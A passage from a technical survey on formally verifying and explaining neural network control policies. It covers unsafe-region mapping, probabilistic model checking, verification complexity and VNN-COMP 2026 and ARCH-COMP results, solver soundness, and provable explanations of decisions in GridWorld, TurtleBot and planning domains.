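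| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
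| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The coverage target for the approximate methods was 90% on VCAS and Dubin's rejoin and 75% on cartpole and lunar lander, so small differences above those targets mean little. RF-ProVe's main advantage is that it needs few pieces. It was also the only method to reach the target on Dubin's rejoin, where ε-ProVe had memory problems. However, ε-ProVe was faster on cartpole and lunar lander.

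In the original paper, the coverage figures refer to the set of states in which one particular action scores highest (or, for Dubin's rejoin, one action in each of two groups). The survey calls these states unsafe, but the actions are not unsafe in themselves. The table therefore shows how well the tools map the states where a policy makes a given decision, not how often the policies fail.

If the target were a real fault, a map with 90% coverage would miss a tenth of the failing states. Such a map is useful for retraining, but a robot that avoids only the mapped states could still fail. To rule that out, an engineer would need an outer region like PREMAP's.

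### Faults in agents that never collided

Corsi and colleagues used ProVe to look for faults in agents that had passed long tests. They measured the adversarial rate, a violation rate that they also computed for separate parts of the input space so that they could map the results.

Their simpler task, Jumping World, is a grid with randomly placed obstacles. The agent observes its position with random noise, whether each of the four neighbouring cells contains an obstacle, and the goal's location. It must never move into an obstacle it has detected. The team trained agents from five random seeds and saved five versions from each. They ran each of the 25 versions for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, without a collision.

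ProVe still found violating inputs for every seed. In a second task, a wheeled robot navigates without a map, using 15 laser readings and the distance and angle to its target. For both tasks, the team also started agents close to the violating inputs and measured how often the agents collided.

| Task and training algorithm | Ordinary collision rate | Adversarial rate | Collision rate near violating inputs |
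|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Robot, PPO | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Robot, TD3 | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

The danger of starting near the first agent's violating inputs came mostly from that agent's own faults, rather than from the difficulty of the location, such as being close to an obstacle. Robot agents from the other four seeds collided in only 1% to 3% of runs when they started near the same inputs. A map of one policy's faults is therefore of little use for another policy.

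The unsafe regions also moved during training, even between versions saved 20 episodes apart. Retraining a policy on one unsafe region may therefore create another. Larger networks tended to have higher adversarial rates. For the robot, the average rose from 1.69% with two layers of 32 units to 4.59% with six layers of 256. Each average covers only four agents, and the results for neighbouring sizes overlap. The activation function made no consistent difference.

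The paper's stated criterion for keeping a Jumping World agent was a success rate of at least 95%, but the averages it reports range from 91% to 95%. The unsuccessful runs ended in loops, not collisions.

### Volume, visits and failed runs

The "risk" of a policy can refer to three different quantities:

- the share of a region's volume in which the policy chooses a bad action, which is the violation rate
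- the chance that the policy chooses a bad action in a state it actually visits
- the chance that a run ends in failure.

The violation rate equals the chance of a bad action only if every state in the region is equally likely to occur. States are rarely equally likely, because the policy's actions help determine which ones it visits.

Suppose cars approach the obstacle at v = 0.5 from random starting distances. They move 0.1 closer in each step, and wrongly go if they land between d = 0.35 and d = 0.4. This interval is half as long as a step, so half of the cars land in it. These cars make two decisions inside the region, a wrong one followed by a correct one, while the others make a single correct decision there. One in three decisions inside the region is therefore wrong, although the violation rate is only 0.625%. Yet none of the cars crashes, because each one brakes in time to stop more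 than 0.15 from the obstacle.

A slow car with v = 0.1 never enters the region, so it has no effect on the violation rate, but it always crashes.

The Jumping World agents visited bad states less often than the volume would suggest. If their 120,000 actions had come from states spread evenly over the region, a rate between 0.05% and 0.09% would have caused 60 to 108 collisions, but there were none. Volume can also be a poor way to rank agents, as the robot results show. Among the TD3 agents, the one with the highest adversarial rate (6.5%) succeeded in 98% of its runs, while the one with the lowest (1.0%) succeeded in 96%.

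Small risks per decision can add up over a run. If each of 1,000 decisions had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the run would fail with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real decisions are rarely independent, so calculating the true figure requires a model of how one state leads to the next.

### Failure probability from a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance that a run fails. It starts from a Markov decision process. A trained policy leaves no choice of action open, so the process and the policy together form a Markov chain, in which each state has a known probability of leading to each other state:

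```
P(s → s′)  =  sum over all actions a of   π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)
```

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, this probability is 1 for that action and 0 for the others.

Let x(s) be the probability of eventually failing from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 if no failure state can be reached from s. For any other state, it is the average of x over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state, and the model checker solves them together.

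Suppose the braking car's brakes stop it 90% of the time and otherwise have no effect. For a car moving at v = 0.5, the crash probabilities at each distance are:

```
x(0.1) = 1                      (it travels 0.1 before the brakes act)
x(0.2) = 0.1 · x(0.1) = 0.1
x(0.3) = 0.1 · x(0.2) = 0.01
x(0.4) = x(0.3)       = 0.01    (the policy goes)
```

If the policy braked at d = 0.4 as required, the crash probability would be 0.1 · x(0.3) = 0.001. The wrong decision, which was harmless with perfect brakes, therefore raises the risk of a crash from 0.1% to 1%.

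*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies this method to policies that choose their actions at random. Assuming that the policy always takes its most probable action is simpler but misses failures caused by less probable actions. Tools such as COOL-MC can build the chain automatically. A shield can use the same kind of probability to block risky actions.

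A chain with one equation per state is impossible when the states are continuous. Bacci and Parker's earlier system, MOSAIC, groups the states into a finite model and bounds the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends this approach to policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy may assign different probabilities to an action in different states of the same group, so the model, called an interval Markov decision process, stores a range for each probability. The method uses mixed-integer programming to help compute safe ranges from the ReLU network, and it splits groups whose ranges are too wide.

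Suppose a policy brakes with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 in every state in a group. If the brakes are perfect and the car has two chances to use them, the crash probability is between 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The 4% upper bound is proved for every state in the group, though the exact probability may differ between states.

These bounds are only as accurate as the transition probabilities in the model. If the brakes in the earlier example worked 80% of the time instead of 90%, the crash probability from d = 0.4 would be 4% instead of 1%.

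## Complexity results and solver comparisons

A policy network computes an action in a fraction of a second, but proving that a property holds for all of its actions can take days. No known algorithm answers every verification query about a ReLU network in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but the best tools now answer many practical queries within minutes.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

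Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

Verification is in NP because a list of which ReLUs are active at the counterexample is a short proof. Given that list, the problem reduces to a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

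The other half of the proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. The clause construction shown earlier works if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs are real numbers. A set of test queries called SAT ReLU deals with this problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the field's annual contest.

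Each input x lies between 0 and 1, and the network has two outputs. The first, y₁, reuses the clause construction. It starts at 1 and subtracts max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))) for the clause "a or b or not c", and a similar term for every other clause. When every input is 0 or 1, y₁ equals 1 only if every clause is true.

Fractional inputs can pass this test even when no true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula. An example is the formula made up of the eight clauses that contain a, b and c in every combination of plain and negated. Every true-or-false assignment makes one of these clauses false. But if a, b and c are all 0.5, the values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every term is 0 and y₁ is 1.

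The other output, y₂, rules out such inputs. One way to write it is to add up, over all variables x,

```
max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)
```

Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so the condition y₂ ≤ 0 allows only true-or-false inputs. In the example, y₂ is 1.5, so the cheat violates this condition.

The query "y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0" is satisfiable exactly when the 3-SAT formula has a solution. The network needs only one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would solve 3-SAT quickly.

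### Counting the cases

If the bounds leave n ReLUs undecided, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. An aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations if all of them are undecided. If the bounds fix 270 of them as active or inactive, at most about a billion combinations remain, and each further ReLU they fix halves that maximum.

Many of the remaining combinations are impossible. For example, both of the braking controller's ReLUs are undecided on the unit square, but their inputs are v − d and d − v, so whenever one is positive the other is negative. A solver therefore has to consider only two of the four combinations.

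Having few inputs also reduces the number of cases to check. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches between its two cases along a straight line. Sixteen lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions, so at most 137 of the 65,536 combinations of cases for 16 units can occur. Later layers subdivide these regions, but a policy with few state variables still starts with far fewer cases than an image network of the same size.

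Verification gets harder when a query covers several decisions. A query about k steps contains k copies of the network, and each copy receives a different state, so a ReLU can be active in one copy and inactive in another. The policy for Amir and colleagues' wheeled robot has 32 ReLUs, so the 12-step queries, the only ones that timed out, have 384.

### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness is a worst-case result and does not imply that a particular trained policy is hard to verify. In 2017, Reluplex took days to check some requirements on the aircraft networks and left five queries unanswered. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 queries about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

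Some queries can be settled without case splitting. Ladner and colleagues report results for SuperSimple, a teaching tool that tries a gradient attack, then computes linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the query. On the aircraft networks, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples and proved 54 of the 139 requirements that hold, but its bounds were not enough to prove the other 85.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its behaviour. The program Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to have more undecided ReLUs, while keeping its output the same for every input.

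Trained networks can still be very hard to verify. In another test that Ladner and colleagues describe, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. It timed out on 5% of the queries overall and on 14% for the worst network.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 queries in 24 sets. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each set received 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

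| Tool | Main method | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation with branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of bounds, set propagation, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Set propagation with branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search combined with bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
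| NNV | Set propagation, from approximate to exact | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

The leading tool solved about 94% of the queries. NeuralSAT is the closest of the five to the classic SMT design. Marabou, the solver used in the robot and congestion-control studies, was not entered.

The totals hide large differences between sets of queries. For six of them, the next table gives the number solved by the best tool.

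| Queries about | Weights per network | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
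| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The networks for road images are among the largest, but they have only five inputs, each confined to a small range, and the best tools solved all but one query. In 2021, Amir and colleagues wrote that no tool could verify industrial networks with millions of parameters. Tools can now prove some properties of networks that large, but for the image classifiers, these properties concern small changes to a single image.

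Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on policies. Many performed about equally well on the first ACAS Xu requirement, but on policies for CartPole, LunarLander and Dubin's rejoin, bound propagation outpaced exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, which both use linear bounds, scaled well.

Those policies were fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions, and each query tested whether sensor noise around a given state could change the action. The small regions around these states favour bound propagation, because narrow input ranges leave few ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. The result may not hold for requirements that cover a large part of the state space, such as those for ACAS Xu.

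### What the competition leaves out

The share of queries solved depends on how the queries were selected, so it is not an estimate of how often verification succeeds in practice. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 queries made the set more challenging by removing those that a basic bound method could prove. As a result, SuperSimple proved none of the rest. For a set about vision transformers, the proposers also removed queries for which they could find a counterexample. Selection also pushes the share upward, because a set enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it.

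The competition's results are also a poor measure of progress over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main sets of queries, and the competition a year later had 13 tools and 24 sets. Scores depend on the best tool each year, so a higher score does not mean that a tool has improved. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding queries designed for year-on-year comparison.

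Most queries concern a single evaluation of one network. A few benchmark sets, such as the one on safety certificates, build the system's dynamics into the network, but no set requires a tool to analyze a policy over a long run.

### Results for whole runs

A separate competition covers controllers together with the systems they control. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe four tools and the same 12 control problems as the year before. They present the results as a survey of what the tools can do and deliberately do not rank them.

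CORA, one of the tools, uses set propagation. It proved 14 of its 23 instances, found a violation in 7 and reached no answer in 2. The table gives some examples.

| Task | Controller's hidden layers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead for 5 seconds | 5 layers of 20 | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height within 5 seconds | 3 layers of 64 | Proved | 33 s |
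| Steer a robot around an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | Proved | 412 s |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below its speed limit for 40 seconds | 2 layers of 256 | No answer | 95 s |

The quadrotor's controller makes 50 decisions in five seconds, many more than the 12 in the robot study's longest queries. CORA can handle this because set propagation never puts all 50 copies of the network into one query. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew until it was useless, which is the usual weakness of set propagation. The missing answer is therefore not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

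CORA verified a cart balancing a pole only after reducing the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width. That leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original starting region.

The docking and navigation controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, and several of the others were trained to imitate an existing controller. All the problems assume known equations of motion.

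### Harder kinds of policy

A camera image has thousands of inputs, and it is hard to specify which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, for example. Most queries therefore allow only tiny changes to a given image. One VNN-COMP benchmark set models the movement of an indoor robot's camera, with examples such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Another set, about an aircraft that taxis by camera, puts an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. However, a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

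**Memory.** A recurrent policy carries a hidden state between decisions, so its action depends on its history as well as its current observation. Verifiers usually unroll the policy for a fixed number of steps, which again requires one copy of the network per step. To cover longer histories, a tool needs the set of hidden states that real histories can produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard methods overestimate this set, so a counterexample may start from a hidden state the policy could never reach. They consider it an open problem to describe the possible histories without listing them all or being too conservative.

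Attention layers in transformers multiply computed values together and apply a softmax, so fixing each ReLU as active or inactive no longer makes the problem linear. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. Their developers shrank them and replaced a standard component to make verification feasible. Each query lets each pixel change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A transformer policy may also take a history of variable length, which a query with a fixed list of inputs does not capture.

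The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Marzari and colleagues describe checking each agent separately, which takes less computation and is easy to run in parallel, but they leave open when separate checks are enough. For example, two cars could each pass a check that they never enter an occupied junction, yet collide by entering an empty one at the same moment.

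If the equations of motion are unknown, a developer can train a second network to imitate the system and verify the policy against that network. One VNN-COMP benchmark set does this for a simplified quadrotor. The proof then applies only to the learned model, so extending it to the real quadrotor requires a bound on how far the quadrotor's behavior can differ from the model's.

These limits matter because robot policies are becoming harder to verify. The quadrotor controller that CORA verified has about 9,000 weights, and the spacecraft controller that it could not verify has about 68,000. Manganaris and colleagues describe much more general policies, including foundation models for robotics, and potential uses such as household assistants and autonomous vehicles. They argue that the complexity that made such systems viable also limits confidence in them. Neither competition includes such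 a policy.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The clearest measured gain in verification speed comes from how the controller is trained. The navigation task has two controllers with the same architecture and goal, but the developers trained one on sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the ordinary one, which it verified only by repeatedly splitting the problem. This comparison covers one pair of controllers and one tool, so the size of the gain may vary.

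Robust training can also make a network less accurate. Among the image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, those trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel classified 84–85% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 57–58% for those trained to tolerate 8/255.

Developers can also choose a network's shape to make verification easier. Kuper and colleagues observed that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for their solver than networks with a few wide ones. They also suggested pruning networks and using lower-precision arithmetic. They presented these as early findings and proposals and gave no timings.

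Abstraction saves time when a rough approximation is enough. NNV, for example, computes a more precise set of outputs only if a rough one doesn't settle the query. SuperSimple's 54 proofs on the aircraft networks give some idea of how much a rough approximation can settle alone. The benefit is clearer for whole runs, because in Vinzent and colleagues' experiments predicate abstraction proved policies safe where the other tools failed.

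Parallel solving is straightforward because each piece of a split problem can go to a different processor. The top five tools in VNN-COMP all used machines with graphics processors, but the competition did not run the same tool with and without a graphics processor, so it does not measure the speedup. In the worst case, the work doubles with each undecided ReLU, so a thousand processors offset only about ten extra undecided ReLUs (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

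Better algorithms and engineering have helped too. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that some returning tools were up to ten times faster than the year before.

A developer can also try to prove a smaller claim, as with the cart and pole, or use a smaller controller, as in the robot study. Amir and colleagues argued in 2021 that controllers for computer networks suit verification because they are moderate in size and their inputs have clear meanings. Small neural networks cannot do every job, but most of the successful case studies on learned policies so far have used them.

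### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. Agate, a new tool, gave 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

These counts probably leave out some false proofs. The organisers do not know the right answer to most queries, so they give an UNSAT answer full points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

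SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its UNSAT answers are unsound. It gave 115 UNSAT answers on the aircraft networks and received no penalties. Those answers were probably right, but SobolBox had not proved them, so a lack of penalties does not show that a solver is sound.

Two sets of queries, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, test for such errors directly. The organisers know every SAT ReLU answer in advance because they know whether each formula has a solution. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers planted where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them.

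The organisers also changed how they judge counterexamples that slightly break the query's limits. Earlier competitions accepted those within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet P exactly, and the organisers ran the network themselves to check the output. If the output missed Q by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

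Checkable proofs would reduce the need to trust the solver's code, which can be difficult to review. Vibecheck's developers say they created their tool over two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Vibecheck came second and had no recorded errors, but that record has the same weakness as SobolBox's. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs like Marabou's certificates, though Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal.

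## Experiments with provable explanations of decisions

The braking controller brakes at a distance of d = 0.1 and a speed of v = 0.9. An engineer might ask whether it does so because of the short distance, the high speed or both. A solver can determine this with the same kind of query that checks safety.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of features that forces the decision as long as they keep their present values, whatever the other features do. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can alter the decision. If the policy N picks action a in state s, the definitions are:

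```
E is abductive:     every allowed x that matches s on E has N(x) = a
C is contrastive:   some allowed x that matches s outside C has N(x) ≠ a
```

The same query checks both abductive and contrastive explanations. P fixes some features at their current values, and Q requires the policy to pick a different action. If the query is UNSAT, the fixed features are an abductive explanation, and if it is SAT, the free features are a contrastive one.

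Suppose the distance d can be anything from 0 to 0.4 and the speed v anything from 0.5 to 1. If d is fixed at 0.1, even the slowest allowed car (v = 0.5) has a brake score of 0.8 and a go score of 0.3, so the distance alone forces braking. If v is fixed at 0.9, the brake score is at least 1, so the speed alone also forces braking. If neither is fixed, braking is not guaranteed, because the car goes at d = 0.4 and v = 0.5.

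On the unit square, the only abductive explanation is now the distance and the speed together, because neither alone guarantees the decision. A car at d = 0.1 goes if its speed is 0.2, and a car at v = 0.9 goes if the obstacle is 0.8 away. The policy, state and decision are the same as before, so an explanation means little without the bounds used to compute it.

### One query per feature

All the features together always force the decision, but listing them tells an engineer nothing. Researchers therefore look for a *minimal* explanation, one in which freeing any single feature would let the decision change. A greedy algorithm finds one with a single query per feature:

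1. Fix every feature at its present value.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for a state with a different action.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, leave the feature free. If it is SAT, fix it again.
4. Repeat with the next feature.

Suppose the algorithm frees the distance first in the smaller braking region. The answer is UNSAT, so the distance stays free. Freeing the speed as well gives SAT, so the result is "speed". If the algorithm frees the speed first, the result is "distance".

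After the algorithm fixes a feature again, it never has to retry freeing it. If freeing the speed allowed another action while the distance was fixed, freeing the speed still allows that action once the distance is also free.

A *minimum* explanation is the smallest minimal explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, by Bassan, Amir and colleagues, illustrates the difference between minimal and minimum with a network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, fixing the first two forces the output but fixing only one of them does not, so the pair is minimal. Fixing the third input alone also forces the output, so it is the minimum. A greedy search ends with the pair if it frees the third input first, and with the third input alone if it frees the first and then the second.

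### Hitting sets

An abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free to vary, and the decision could change. A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is a *hitting set* of that collection. The minimal abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped.

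On the unit square, changing either the distance or the speed alone can alter the braking decision, so a hitting set must contain both features, as the explanation found above does. In the smaller region, the decision can change only if both features change, so either feature alone is a hitting set.

Another way to find a minimum explanation is therefore to list the minimal contrastive explanations and compute the smallest set that shares an element with each of them. Computing this set is NP-hard, but modern optimisation solvers can usually do it. The list is often easy to start because small input changes tend to alter a neural network's decision, so many contrastive explanations are small. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, adds that both kinds of explanation correspond to sets that SAT researchers already knew how to compute. An abductive explanation corresponds to a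 set of constraints that contradict each other, but no longer do if any one is removed. A contrastive explanation corresponds to a set of constraints whose removal ends the contradiction.

### Explaining a whole run

Bassan, Amir and colleagues extended these definitions to a run of k decisions. A k-step explanation selects a set of features from each state in the run, written E₁ to Eₖ, some of which may be empty. It has to force every action in every run that the environment allows:

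```
T(x₁, x₂)  and … and  T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
and  each xᵢ matches the original state sᵢ on Eᵢ
     implies   N(x₁) = a₁  and … and  N(xₖ) = aₖ
```

The slow braking car, for example, starts at d = 1 and v = 0.1, chooses "go" 50 times and hits the obstacle. Its starting speed alone explains all 50 decisions, because a car this slow chooses "go" at every distance on the unit square, and "go" never changes its speed. Explaining each decision separately would list 50 features, one per state, and hide their shared cause.

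The paper describes four ways to compute such explanations.

The one-shot method builds a query with k copies of the network and explains it as if it were a single decision. It accounts for everything that links the steps, but the queries become very large.

The independent method uses the solver to explain each decision separately, then combines the results. The combined set always forces the actions, but it may be far from minimal because the method ignores the links between states.

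**Incremental.** This method starts with every feature of every state fixed. It then runs the greedy algorithm on the first state, followed by the second, and so on. By the time it reaches the second state, the features it kept in the first have already forced action a₁. The query can therefore treat a₁ as known:

```
T(x₁, a₁, x₂)
and  x₁ matches s₁ on E₁,   x₂ matches s₂ on E₂
and  N(x₂) ≠ a₂
```

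Each query contains only one copy of the network, for the decision under examination, even though later queries contain more transitions. Later decisions need no checking. All their features are still fixed, so they cannot change if the present action cannot change.

The last method, Reverse, finds minimum explanations using hitting sets. It finds the contrastive explanations of each decision, then works backwards through the run to check whether each change could happen. Some changes require an earlier change too. For example, if a target's position carries over from one step to the next, it cannot differ in the second step unless it already differed in the first. The method discards changes that the earlier steps rule out and computes the smallest set that hits the rest.

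### Results on GridWorld and TurtleBot

The team tested the methods on two kinds of agents, using Marabou as the solver. In GridWorld, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid receives its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and four obstacle readings, and moves in one of four directions. Its network has two layers of 8 units. The second kind of agent performs the Turtlebot navigation task from the robot study, here using a network with two layers of 32 units.

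The experiments used 100 recorded runs for each task, each 6 to 14 steps long in GridWorld and 6 to 8 in TurtleBot. Explaining every initial part of each run gave 931 GridWorld problems and 647 TurtleBot problems. The time limit was three hours per step.

| Goal | Method | GridWorld: time, features, solved | TurtleBot: time, features, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One-shot | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
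| Minimal | Independent | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
| Minimum | One-shot | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
| Minimum | Independent | 4 s, 35, 98.3% | 77 s, 17, 100% |
| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Minimum | Reverse | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

The times and sizes are averages. The independent method appears under both goals because it can combine either minimal or minimum explanations of single decisions, but the combined set may be neither minimal nor minimum.

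For minimal explanations in GridWorld, avoiding the extra copies of the network made the search about 300 times faster. The gain was much smaller on TurtleBot, where the incremental method still took almost 13 minutes. For minimum explanations, only the reverse method both guaranteed the smallest set and solved most of the problems.

Each method's average covers only the problems it solved, so the averages are not directly comparable. In GridWorld, the one-shot and reverse methods should both return the smallest explanation for a given problem, yet their average sizes are 14 and 7, respectively. Unless some of the one-shot method's answers were not true minimums, the difference would have to come from which problems it solved.

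In one eight-step GridWorld run, the agent observes 64 values. A minimum explanation of the run consists of five of these values, which are enough to force the agent to follow the same path. They are part of its starting position and one obstacle reading from the sixth step.

### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are widely used to rank features by importance. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around an input, and SHAP divides the output among the features using Shapley values, a formula from game theory. Neither method proves that its top-ranked features force the decision.

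Bassan, Amir and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to select as many features as their own explanation contained, then checked whether those features forced the actions. For single decisions in GridWorld, LIME's selection was valid 15% of the time and SHAP's 2%. On TurtleBot, the figures were 20% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method exceeded 2.1% on either task, and for runs of at least seven steps, neither produced a valid selection.

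This test is demanding because it allowed LIME and SHAP only as many features as the smallest possible explanation contains, so a single unnecessary feature meant failure. A longer list from either method might have been sufficient more often. The results show that a feature can have a high importance score without helping to force the decision, but they provide less evidence about whether the rankings are useful for other purposes.

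Marques-Silva criticizes SHAP more strongly, arguing that the way it applies Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter, and he cites proofs of this. He blames the game that SHAP defines, not Shapley values themselves, and describes newer tools that define the game using sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction. He helped introduce abductive explanations in 2019, so he is defending his own field.

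### Explaining plans from the starting state

In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023) studied policies for planning problems, in which the effects of every action are known exactly. Because the starting state and the actions determine every later state, an explanation never needs features from later states. It is a set of facts about the starting state that guarantees the whole sequence of actions.

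In one example, Yvette has to use a toll road to reach her holiday destination but has no pass or cash. The policy sends her to a cash machine to withdraw money, then to the toll gate. An explanation should mention that she is on the wrong side of the toll road and lacks both a pass and cash. But one version of the policy has her withdraw cash only when it is sunny, and otherwise has her buy a pass online once she is at the machine.

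The algorithm finds this oddity by freeing one fact at a time. When it frees the day of the week, every decision stays the same. When it then frees the weather, Yvette still drives to the cash machine, but once she is there, the solver finds a rainy state in which she buys a pass instead. The algorithm therefore puts "sunny" back into the explanation, where a user can notice that the weather should not affect her decision.

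The method depends on a decomposition theorem. Let z₁ be the facts held fixed at the start, and let each later set zᵢ₊₁ be zᵢ after the effects of action aᵢ. Then:

```
z₁ explains a₁, …, aₙ   exactly when   zᵢ explains aᵢ for every i
```

A query about n decisions therefore becomes n separate queries, each with one copy of the network. The algorithm can also stop early. For example, if Yvette withdraws cash, she has cash afterwards whether or not she had any before, so later decisions cannot depend on whether she had cash at the start. For n decisions and m state variables, the number of solver calls is at most proportional to n × m.

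Selvey and colleagues tested this on policies for four standard planning domains, using a mixed-integer solver. The table shows the share of problems that the policy solved and, of those, the share that the algorithm could explain within three hours (four for Gripper).

| Domain | Problems | Solved by the policy | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack 2 to 10 blocks | 90 | 71% | 100% |
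| Gripper: a robot moves 1 to 15 balls between two rooms | 15 | 100% | 93% |
| 3-puzzle: slide three tiles on a 2 × 2 grid | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Parking: rearrange 2 cars among 2 to 4 kerbs | 22 | 55% | 100% |

In Gripper, plans had up to 41 actions, and explaining them took between 16 and 1,442 solver calls. Most explanations contained about a quarter of the input facts, which gave the locations of the balls and the robot. A simpler algorithm that puts a copy of the network for every step into one query was five to ten times slower and could not explain Gripper problems with more than four balls.

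The team kept these policies small by training them to use few connections, and ordinary versions were too large for the solver. The team also left 10 problems out of the results because the solver's answers violated its constraints by more than 0.5.

### Finding the value at which the answer changes

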